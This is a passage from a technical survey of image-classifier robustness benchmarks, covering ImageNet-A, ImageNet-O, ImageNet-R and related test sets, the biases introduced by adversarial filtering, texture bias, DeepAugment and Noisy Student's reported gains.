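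That conclusion needs some care because DeiT's training included Mixup, an augmentation method that by itself added about four points to a ResNet-50's score. More importantly, the comparison does not adjust for accuracy on ordinary images, and a network only slightly better than ResNet-50 on those images can score far higher on ImageNet-A.

### ImageNet-O and unknown objects

A classifier must assign one of its known labels even to an unfamiliar object, but engineers could treat low confidence as a warning. Basart gives the examples of a robot that hands control to an operator and a medical system that refers an unusual scan to a doctor. Researchers call the task of recognizing unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection.

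To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, the larger collection that includes them. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images, kept those it classified with high confidence, and selected clear ones by hand. One image shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops class but belongs to none of the standard classes. Earlier tests had used anomalies such as textures or synthetic blobs, which a detector could separate from ordinary photographs by crude visual statistics. ImageNet-22K was collected in the same way as the standard set, so ImageNet-O differs from that set mainly in the kinds of objects shown.

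The anomaly score is the classifier's highest class probability with a minus sign in front:

$$s(x)=-\max_k p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class *k* for image *x*. A less confident prediction gives a higher anomaly score. Researchers mix the 2,000 unknown images with validation images from 200 ImageNet classes and flag every image whose score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that get flagged. Moving the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and the ImageNet-O score is the area under this curve (AUPR), which is 100% for a perfect detector.

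A detector that flags images at random has an area under the precision-recall curve of about 16.67% on ImageNet-O, not 50%. The test mixes 2,000 unknown images with 10,000 ordinary ones (50 ImageNet validation images for each of 200 classes), so the detector's precision is about 2,000/12,000 at every threshold.

ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected unknown images that a network of the same design classified with high confidence. ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks reached 23.9% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so the changes that improved results on ImageNet-A helped only a little here. Other ways of computing the anomaly score did not help much either. Adding a separate branch to the network to estimate its confidence gave 14.3%, worse than the simple method.

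ImageNet-O only works for classifiers that have not trained on ImageNet-22K, because that collection contains the supposedly unknown classes, and probably many of the test images, with their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that training on it makes the test trivial. They therefore give little weight to the 21.86% that a ResNet-50 reached after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The restriction rules out many later vision models, which trained on far more than the 1,000 classes.

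Test sets of this kind can also mistakenly include images that contain objects from the familiar classes. *In or Out?* (2023) found that many detectors work better than researchers had thought once these images are removed. A filter for high confidence seems especially likely to collect them. For example, if a picture labelled "verdigris" also contains a fountain, a classifier may correctly identify the fountain with high confidence. The manual check for ImageNet-O should have removed many of these cases, but two later sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, put more emphasis on manual checking. NINCO has 5,879 individually inspected images, and ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes ImageNet-O alongside these two sets.

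### Adversarial to which model?

The name "natural adversarial examples" broadens the term "adversarial examples", because the researchers selected photographs for ImageNet-A that fooled a classifier, rather than designing them to do so. Basart also calls them "hard-negative examples", a plainer name that doesn't imply an attacker.

The original name is still defensible. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, point out that an attacker could use ordinary, easily found photographs without altering pixels or having access to the model. The photographs in ImageNet-A fool many networks, so they would be useful to such an attacker. But a photograph is adversarial only relative to a particular model, and ImageNet-A's were chosen because a network with a 2015 design misclassified them.

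In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes for a large collection of models. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50, which they call a "knee". Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each percentage point gained on ordinary images brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that researchers had not filtered to keep images a model misclassified, the initial drop was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly.

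A made-up example shows why filtering can cause this. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and researchers keep the other 100 as a hard test. A new network corrects 15 of ResNet-50's mistakes but makes five new ones, so it classifies 910 correctly. Its overall accuracy is only one point higher, but it scores 15% on the hard test, where ResNet-50 scores zero. The five new mistakes don't lower that score because those photographs are not in the test. The real ImageNet-A also involved other image sources and selection by hand, so this arithmetic explains the direction of the effect but not the exact slope.

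The same effect can put models in an unexpected order. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, that had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, 75.75%. On ImageNet-A, the transformer scored 9.64% and the ResNet-50 scored 0.21%. Even AlexNet, which scored only 56.16% on ordinary ImageNet, beat the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A with 1.75%. The transformer may have had other advantages, since the two networks differ in more than their basic design. AlexNet's result is harder to explain without the filter, although the difference is small.

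*Natural Adversarial Objects* shows a similar pattern in object detection, where a model must both find and name the objects in a picture. Lau and colleagues ran the detector EfficientDet-D7 on a large public image collection, looked for confident mistakes, and kept 7,934 images after human checks. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. All the detectors did much worse on the new images than on a standard test, but D7, which had been used to select them, lost the most. Its score fell from 53.4 to 13.6, below that of the smaller EfficientDet-D4, which fell from 49.3 to 15.0.

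Researchers in language processing had already seen scores on a filtered test rise quickly. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, asks for the most plausible continuation of a situation, and its makers had used models to filter out easy questions. According to Taori and colleagues, the best model scored 59% when SWAG appeared, while a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86%. It seems unlikely that language models acquired human-level common sense in that time. Taori and colleagues take both cases as evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

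Using a stronger model as the filter does not solve the problem. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal features and removed the questions these classifiers could answer. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all the models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

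However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Models related to the filter also lost more than others, and human annotators disagreed on a larger share of the questions in the filtered tests. Such a test may compare models mainly on its most disputed answers.

The parallel with ImageNet-A is imperfect. Hendrycks and colleagues note that language researchers usually removed only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A kept only the hardest ones from a huge pool. They also report that weaker models often had little trouble with the filtered language examples, whereas both weaker and stronger image networks did poorly on the ImageNet-A photographs. But the effects of selection are no less of a concern when the selection is more extreme.

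Taesiri and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much stronger filter. Their test set, ImageNet-Hard, consists of images that a version of CLIP misclassified at every one of 324 combinations of zoom and position. CLIP itself scores 1.86% on this set. AlexNet, a far weaker network on nearly every other test, scores 7.34%, and the best model they tried reached 39%. Disputed labels were a problem here too. A first inspection flagged 3,133 of 13,630 images as ambiguous, and the researchers removed 2,280 of them after human review. They estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still faulty after further cleaning.

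A correct answer on ImageNet-A still shows that a network can recognize an image ResNet-50 misclassified, but comparisons with ResNet-50 are misleading. The filter partly guaranteed ResNet-50's near-zero score, so a rise from 2% to 28% exaggerates how much image recognition improved. Comparisons between newer networks are safer because the filter targeted neither of them, though a network closely related to ResNet-50 may still be at a disadvantage.

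### Background, clutter and zoom

Filtering explains why ResNet-50 scores so low, but not what makes the photographs difficult. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that the backgrounds made them difficult. They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A were often small, surrounded by clutter or in unusual places, such as a stingray lying on a shore. They examined 100 of the images with a technique that highlights the regions that influence a model's prediction. In about 70% of the misclassified images, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

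Ten volunteers then cut out the target objects by hand. On the cropped images, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object when the picture is resized for the network, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with the objects close to their original size, and accuracy was 16.94%. They attributed the rise from 0% to 16.94% mainly to removing the background, and the remaining eight points to the larger size of the objects.

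The split is probably too simple. ResNet-50 scores zero on the original pictures because researchers selected pictures it got wrong, so any substantial change to a picture could lead it to the right answer. Some of the first 17 points may therefore come from undoing the selection. But cropping also helped networks that were not used to select the pictures. ResNeXt-101 went from 5.85% to 34.80%, and a version of EfficientNet-B7 went from 44.73% to 59.63%. Background and size clearly matter, though exactly how much each contributes is uncertain.

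Li and colleagues also tried to automate the same idea by training object detectors to find likely objects before naming them. A detector built on EfficientNet-B7 scored 53.95% on ImageNet-A, compared with 44.70% for the classifier alone. They described this as the best result for a model trained only on ImageNet, but acknowledged that Noisy Student, a larger network with extra training images, had reached 83.7%. The detectors had some additional help from training on boxes that people had drawn around objects.

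Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from almost zero to 14.58% by enlarging each photograph and keeping the centre. The same kind of zoom brought ViT-B/32 to 24.69%, more than the best ResNet in the original paper. Zooming in on the centre helps because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be there. When the researchers allowed several zoom levels at each of nine positions, ResNet-50 did about 25 percentage points better at the centre than at the worst position. On ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the difference was at most about five points.

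A network could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. But centre zooming did not help CLIP, which scored 71.28% without it, so CLIP's lead over the older networks must come from something else.

In object detection, Lau and colleagues found that replacing an object's surroundings changed the detector's output little, and that the detector relied mostly on texture inside the box. This differs from Li and colleagues' result but does not really contradict it. A detector locates an object before naming it, so the background is less useful for naming it. The texture result suggests that removing clutter would leave many errors in place.

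To measure those errors, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 tighter crops that ResNet-50 still misclassified. While cropping the original images, they removed 127, or 1.7% of ImageNet-A, for containing multiple objects or unrecognisable targets. One picture labelled as an ambulance did not contain an ambulance. Faulty labels therefore explain little of the low scores on ImageNet-A.

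Two trained people classified a sample of 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. These scores probably overstate what an average person would achieve, because Li and colleagues had excluded two other volunteers who scored below 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Both scores are well below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for ImageNet-A, though the second filtering may have made ImageNet-A-Plus harder. The best network that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet-A-Plus scored 49.57%.

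## Changes of style and setting: ImageNet-R and its companion sets

ImageNet-R avoids the main difficulty with ImageNet-A because Hendrycks and colleagues did not use a classifier to choose its pictures. It contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 gets 63.9% of them wrong, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes, and the selection did not force that result. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes a filter for ImageNet-R that kept only ResNet-50's mistakes, but this looks like a mix-up with ImageNet-A, since the paper describes no such filter and ResNet-50 gets more than a third of the pictures right.

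### Collecting the renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues collected paintings, drawings and other depictions of the kind ImageNet had excluded. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "graffiti", "plush object" and "tattoo". For a query like "lighthouse cartoon", crowd workers picked out the pictures that showed cartoon lighthouses. Graduate students then removed pictures that were mislabeled or fit more than one label.

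The researchers favoured classes that people often depict, so strawberries were a better choice than radiators. More than half of the 200 classes are animals, including about 30 breeds of dog. They also wanted to avoid distinctions that are hard to make in a drawing, but the list includes both toy and standard poodles, which must be difficult to tell apart in a cartoon.

### Texture bias

Hendrycks and colleagues expected renditions to be hard because of earlier work on texture bias, the tendency of a classifier to rely more on an object's surface pattern than on its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues measured this tendency in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet. They used software to repaint one picture in the texture of another. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant,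 ResNet-50 labelled the picture an Indian elephant.

The full test had 1,280 such images, which people and networks sorted into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 42.9% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50, the more accurate of the two networks, therefore had the stronger texture bias.

One likely reason is that classifying ImageNet pictures requires little knowledge of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from 9×9-pixel patches. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They then repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

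An embroidered dog has roughly the outline of a dog but thread instead of fur, so a classifier that depends on fur should fail on it. But a classifier could also fail on renditions because cartoonists exaggerate proportions and change colours, or because a tattoo of a dog has skin behind it instead of grass.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the evidence for texture bias. They point out that the repainting also spread the second object's texture over the background, so texture filled more of the picture than shape did. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

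Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away fine texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The pieces still had their texture, so a network that relied only on texture should still have classified the pictures well. Burgert and colleagues concluded that older CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the shuffling.

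The shuffling result is more convincing than the smoothing result, because smoothing left about half of the texture by the researchers' own measure. For ImageNet-R, the criticism mostly changes the explanation of the failures. A rendition can alter local contours as well as surface texture, so ResNet-50's high error is consistent with reliance on either.

It is also unclear whether relying more on shape improves a classifier. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that models with a stronger preference for shape tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, though this is only a correlation.

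### Four ways to make a classifier more robust

Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-R to test four proposals from earlier research: building larger models, adding self-attention (extra layers that help a network relate distant parts of an image), using more varied data augmentation, and pretraining on more data. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
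|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0% | 63.2% |
| + adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| + speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| + artistic style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| + AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 percentage points. This was surprising because the same pretraining had raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by about nine points. A network pretrained on Instagram pictures did far better, but it may have already seen renditions during pretraining, since Instagram has many of them.

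Larger models had lower error rates. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and its error rate was about five percentage points lower. One form of self-attention slightly reduced ResNet-50's error, but another raised ResNet-152's from 58.7% to 60.0%, even though it made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs.

ResNet-50 gained most from augmentation that changes how training images look. Style transfer has an advantage on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, because its training images borrow their styles from paintings. DeepAugment did slightly better without using any artworks, so familiarity with paintings cannot fully explain the gains. Hendrycks and colleagues took the gains as support for the texture bias hypothesis and as evidence against Taori and colleagues' view that such interventions do not help with natural shifts.

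They also reported the gap between the two error rates, which can mislead in the same way as relative mCE. Adversarial training gave the smallest gap of any ResNet-50 in the table, 43.5 points, but the highest error on ImageNet-R. The gap was small only because adversarial training had raised the error on ordinary photographs so much.

### How DeepAugment makes its images

Most augmentation methods alter the pixels directly, for example by rotating a picture or changing its colours. DeepAugment passes the picture through a neural network that outputs another picture, and alters that network's computations as it runs. Hendrycks and colleagues used two existing networks, one designed to compress and rebuild images and the other to increase their resolution.

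As a training photograph passes through the network, the program applies randomly chosen operations to the weights and to the signals between layers, such as setting some values to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. The object in the distorted output usually remains recognisable, so the picture keeps its original label. The researchers ran the whole training set through both networks, saved the two distorted copies, and trained the classifier on these and the clean photographs.

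The two networks did not need to be good at their original jobs. In a variant called Noise2Net, the researchers replaced them with a small network whose weights were random and changed with every batch of images. Each of its four blocks adds a random transformation to its input:

$$\mathrm{Block}(x)=x+\varepsilon\, f_{\Theta}(x)$$

Here $f_{\Theta}$ is a group of layers with random weights Θ, and ε, drawn between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength of the distortion. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 57.8% for the original method. Using all three networks lowered the error to 56.0%. The variety of the distortions therefore seems to matter more than anything the image networks had learned.

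DeepAugment combined with AugMix also lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 53.6, but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%.

### Shopfronts and clothes

Renditions differ from photographs in many ways at once. Hendrycks and colleagues used each image's metadata to vary one factor at a time in two companion sets.

StreetView StoreFronts contains images of shopfronts cropped from Google Street View and sorted into 20 kinds of business, such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The training set has 200,000 images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. The researchers tested classifiers on images from earlier years, from an older camera, or from France.

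Changing the camera or the year had little effect on ResNet-50's error, but changing the country more than doubled it. The error was 27.2% on new images like those in training, 28.6% on images from the old camera, 27.7% on images from 2017 and 56.7% on images from France. No augmentation method changed this much, and the error on French images ranged from 55.4% with AugMix to 59.3% with style transfer. DeepAugment made the classifier slightly worse both on images like those in training and on French ones.

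The researchers pointed to differences in architecture and shopfront design. French words on the signs may have contributed too. The researchers could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentation methods. The result therefore does not show whether a larger model or more pretraining would have helped in France.

DeepFashion Remixed rearranges DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing photographs. The 48,000 training images show clothes at medium size, partly covered, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. A picture may contain several garments, so a classifier has to give every label that applies and is scored by mean average precision, where higher is better.

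ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under the training conditions and averaged 55.1 across the eight test sets, with scores ranging from 39.4 for small garments to 73.3 for the strongest zoom. Some of the loss is probably due to missing information, since a heavily covered skirt is harder for any classifier to recognise.

Every method slightly raised the average under changed conditions, but it remained 22.1 to 23.4 points below the ordinary score. ImageNet-21K pretraining did best, adding 3.2 points to both scores. Even Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images to imitate covered objects, helped less with heavily covered clothes than style transfer did.

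### Robustness as more than one number

Hendrycks and colleagues argued from these results that researchers should not treat robustness as a single quantity like accuracy. The table gives their summary, which they describe as highly simplified. "Yes" means they found evidence that a method helped, and "no" means they found little or none.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
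|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Varied augmentation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |

Robustness does not appear to be one property, because none of the four methods helped on every test. The best evidence comes from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, where the methods rank differently even though both tests use the same kind of classifier.

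The DeepFashion Remixed column is weaker evidence, since that test changes the task as well as the images. Basart reports in his dissertation that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to transfer to tasks with several labels per image, so the methods may have failed on clothing because of the labels rather than the changes in size or viewpoint. The argument also covers only the methods and amounts of data available in 2020, so it does not rule out a future method that helps on every test.

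Hendrycks and colleagues recommended testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Both work with any ImageNet classifier, whereas the clothing and shopfront sets require researchers to train a new one.

### ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet

Later papers often report results on ImageNet-R alongside two sets from other groups. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). It has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The group searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed unsuitable results by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

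AlexNet got 12% of the sketches right. Wang and colleagues trained it to rely less on small patches of the image, which raised the figure by one percentage point. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports a larger gain, from 10.3% to 18.1%, after training AlexNet on images with randomly altered textures.

ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. It leaves out that set's mirrored duplicates, some completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. Because the two sets share some pictures as well as a theme, they are not independent tests of a model.

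ObjectNet contains only photographs, taken in deliberately varied ways. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (*ObjectNet*, 2019) asked thousands of crowd workers to photograph household objects at home. The workers followed a phone app's instructions on which of four rooms to use, how to turn the object and which of three viewpoints to shoot from. The researchers kept 50,000 of 95,824 photographs, covering 313 classes. Only 113 of these classes are also in ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in those 113.

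On the shared classes, classifiers from AlexNet to the best of 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Its accuracy differed between the easiest and hardest conditions by about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on the set, but to test how hard it was, they retrained ResNet-152's last layer on 64 photographs per class. It reached only 50%. They also put a one-pixel red border around every image so that researchers can spot copies in training data collected from the web.

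*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the reported drop because the classifiers had to label whole scenes, often with several objects, instead of the target object alone. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly central and many of the backgrounds as uncluttered, so the problem is probably worse in some pictures than in others. The criticism also affects their estimate that people score about 95%, because the seven people they tested said which objects were present in a scene, which is easier than guessing which one the photographer had in mind.

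## Noisy Student and the first industry headline results

In July 2019, within days of the release of ImageNet-A, Emin Orhan of New York University posted a robustness evaluation of image classifiers that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram images. The networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main results table were trained only on ImageNet, so Orhan's scores were early evidence of how a far larger training set affects performance on these tests. Google researchers soon treated his scores as the previous best and reported their own in the abstract of a paper about ImageNet accuracy.

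### Facebook's Instagram models

Facebook first trained its networks to predict the tags that users attached to Instagram pictures. These tags are free but often wrong or irrelevant, so researchers call the method weakly supervised learning, or WSL. Facebook then trained the networks further on ImageNet. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared one of them with a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet, and tested three larger WSL networks. Lower values are better for the mCE, the relative mCE and the flip rate (mFR).

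| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | Relative mCE | ImageNet-P mFR | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 | 10.2% |
| Same design, with Instagram | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| Largest Instagram network | 85.4% | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 | 61.0% |

The Instagram pictures raised ordinary accuracy by only about three points, but they lowered the mCE by 15 points and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 35. Making the network larger lowered the mCE by another six points and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by almost 16 more. The larger network improved stability more than the new data did, lowering the flip rate by 11 points compared with about seven.

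Orhan attributed the whole difference between the first two rows to training data. That seems broadly right, but Instagram pictures differ from ImageNet's in kind as well as number, so the comparison does not show whether the quantity or the variety of the data caused the difference.

Orhan's ImageNet-A figures changed between versions of the paper. In August 2019 he reported 2.3% for the ImageNet-only network and 16.6% for the largest Instagram one, and concluded that a billion pictures had not addressed what made the test hard. The final version, from December, gives 10.2% and 61.0%. The *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, which accompany the ImageNet-A paper, also give 10.2% for the first network, which supports the correction. The revised scores undercut the August conclusion because they show that more data helped a great deal.

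His caveat about adversarial attacks held up better. He used projected gradient descent (PGD), in which an attacker with access to the network's weights repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the error, keeping the total change within a limit. After 10 nudges, the ImageNet-only network classified no images correctly, while the Instagram networks still got 30% to 41% right. After 50 nudges within the same limit, all of them were at or below 0.3%, so the Instagram networks had slowed the attacker's search without removing the weakness. A network that other researchers had trained specifically against such attacks fell only from 55.7% to 47.9% between 10 and 50 nudges, although it was much less accurate on clean images, at 65.3%.

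Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that errors on common corruptions and vulnerability to attack are the average case and the worst case of one underlying sensitivity. If so, models that improve on one should also improve on the other. Orhan found his ten-step results consistent with this, but the 50-step results are harder to reconcile with it. They do not refute it, because his attacks could change pixels by up to 6% of an image's largest pixel value. That is about 15 on the usual scale of 255, nearly twice the common limit of eight, so a modest gain against smaller changes would not have shown up.

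Orhan also ran the shape-and-texture test by Geirhos and colleagues. The ImageNet-only network chose the shape 25.9% of the time and the largest Instagram network 42.8%, still far less often than people do.

Orhan concluded in August that simply scaling up object classification was unlikely to produce humanlike vision. He also suggested that ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P might be better measures of further progress than ImageNet accuracy, because the Instagram models had improved so much more on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich had made a similar suggestion about corruption robustness.

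### How Noisy Student works

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) wanted to use extra images without needing labels or even tags. Three of the four researchers were at Google, and the fourth, Eduard Hovy, was at Carnegie Mellon University. Their method is a form of self-training, in which one classifier labels images for another to learn from. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that Google designed in sizes from B0 to B7, and built a larger one called L2, which has 480 million parameters compared with B7's 66 million.

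The method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled images.
2. Have the teacher classify a large collection of unlabelled images. Its predictions become pseudo-labels, which stand in for human labels.
3. Train a student network, as large as the teacher or larger, on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, while disturbing both the images and the student's own computations.
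4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

The unlabelled images came from JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million. JFT has labels, but Xie and colleagues ignored them. They removed copies of ImageNet's validation images, which also protects ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, since both consist of altered validation images, but not ImageNet-A, whose photographs come from elsewhere.

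Xie and colleagues ran a small EfficientNet on all 300 million images and dropped those whose most likely class had a confidence of 0.3 or less. They then kept up to 130,000 of the highest-confidence images for each ImageNet class and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This gave 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.

The student minimises the sum of two average errors:

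$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f^{\text{noised}}(x_i,\theta)\big)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(\tilde{y}_i,\,f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde{x}_i,\theta)\big)$$

The first term covers the *n* ImageNet images $x_i$ with their human labels $y_i$, and the second covers the *m* unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_i$ with their pseudo-labels $\tilde{y}_i$. The function *f* is the student with parameters θ, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the student gives the correct class a low probability. Each pseudo-label is normally the teacher's full list of 1,000 probabilities. Xie and colleagues found that the full list worked slightly better than a single best guess on images that fit no ImageNet class well.

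In Noisy Student training, the teacher labels clean images using its whole network, while the student has to predict the same labels from distorted images with parts of its network randomly switched off. Without this noise, a student of the same design would have nothing more to learn from the unlabelled images once it reproduced the teacher's labels exactly, so it would seem to have little chance of surpassing the teacher.

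Xie and colleagues used three kinds of noise. RandAugment distorts the picture with two randomly chosen operations, such as rotating it or changing its contrast. Dropout sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero, and stochastic depth skips whole layers at random. With dropout and stochastic depth, the student uses only part of its network at each training step. The teacher uses its whole network, so its answer resembles an average over many partial networks, which is usually better than the answer of any one of them.

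Xie and colleagues trained their best model in three rounds, starting with B7 as the teacher. The first L2 student reached 87.6% on ImageNet, then served as the teacher for a second L2, which reached 88.1%. In the last round, they doubled the number of unlabelled images in each training step, from 14 to 28 per labelled image, and accuracy rose to 88.4%. Training an L2 at the lower ratio took six days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips.

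### Separating the causes of the robustness gains

In their abstract, Xie and colleagues report three robustness results besides the 88.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 61.0% to 83.7%, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 45.7 to 28.3, and the flip rate on ImageNet-P fell from 27.8 to 12.2. Each starting figure is Orhan's score for Facebook's largest network. Google's model differs from Facebook's in its design, extra images, training method and, for two of the tests, the size of the test images, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one change.

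The table separates some of these changes. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P each come in two versions, with images 224 or 299 pixels wide, and Facebook's scores come from the 224-pixel version.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | mCE, 224 px | mCE, 299 px | mFR, 224 px | mFR, 299 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's largest network | 85.4% | 61.0% | 45.7 | – | 27.8 | – |
| EfficientNet-L2, no extra images | 85.5% | 49.6% | 47.5 | 42.5 | 27.2 | 23.7 |
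| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 88.4% | 83.7% | 30.0 | 28.3 | 14.2 | 12.2 |

Larger test images account for a small part of Noisy Student's lead over Facebook on ImageNet-C. At 224 pixels, the size used for Facebook's model, Noisy Student's mCE is 30.0, which reduces the improvement from 17.4 points to 15.7. Image size matters more for the plain L2. The same model beats Facebook's record when tested at 299 pixels but is slightly worse at 224.

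Google's records did not come from its network design alone. Without extra images, L2 roughly matched Facebook's network on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P and did clearly worse on ImageNet-A. It still scored 49.6% on ImageNet-A, far above the 6.1% of ResNet-152, which was also trained only on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from how ImageNet-A was filtered, which penalised ResNet-50 and probably closely related networks. L2 also accepts much larger images than a standard ResNet, which may help with the small objects common in ImageNet-A.

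The fairest measure of Noisy Student is therefore the difference between the last two rows. At 224 pixels, the method lowered L2's mCE by 17.5 points and nearly halved its flip rate. It also added 34 points on ImageNet-A, more than the 23-point gain that the abstract implies. Average accuracy on the corrupted images rose 13.9 points, from 62.6% to 76.5%, almost five times the 2.9-point gain on ordinary images. These raw differences do not show how much the model gained beyond what its higher accuracy on ordinary images would predict, which is what effective robustness measures.

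The distortions used in training overlapped a little with those in the tests. RandAugment can change a picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness, and brightness and contrast are two of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types. It can also rotate and shift pictures, as ImageNet-P does. Xie and colleagues disclosed this overlap, as Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers to do. They pointed out that the plain L2 had also used RandAugment, and that Facebook had varied brightness and contrast. Two of 15 types are too few to explain a drop of 17.5 points in the mCE. However, the student was trained with these distortions on millions of additional pictures, so the plain L2 is not a perfect control.

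Xie and colleagues called the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P surprising because they had not deliberately optimised for robustness. This slightly overstates the surprise, since they had trained the student to give the same answer for a distorted picture as the teacher gave for a clean one, which is close to what both tests measure. The gain on ImageNet-A is more surprising, because none of the augmentation methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried had added much more than five points there.

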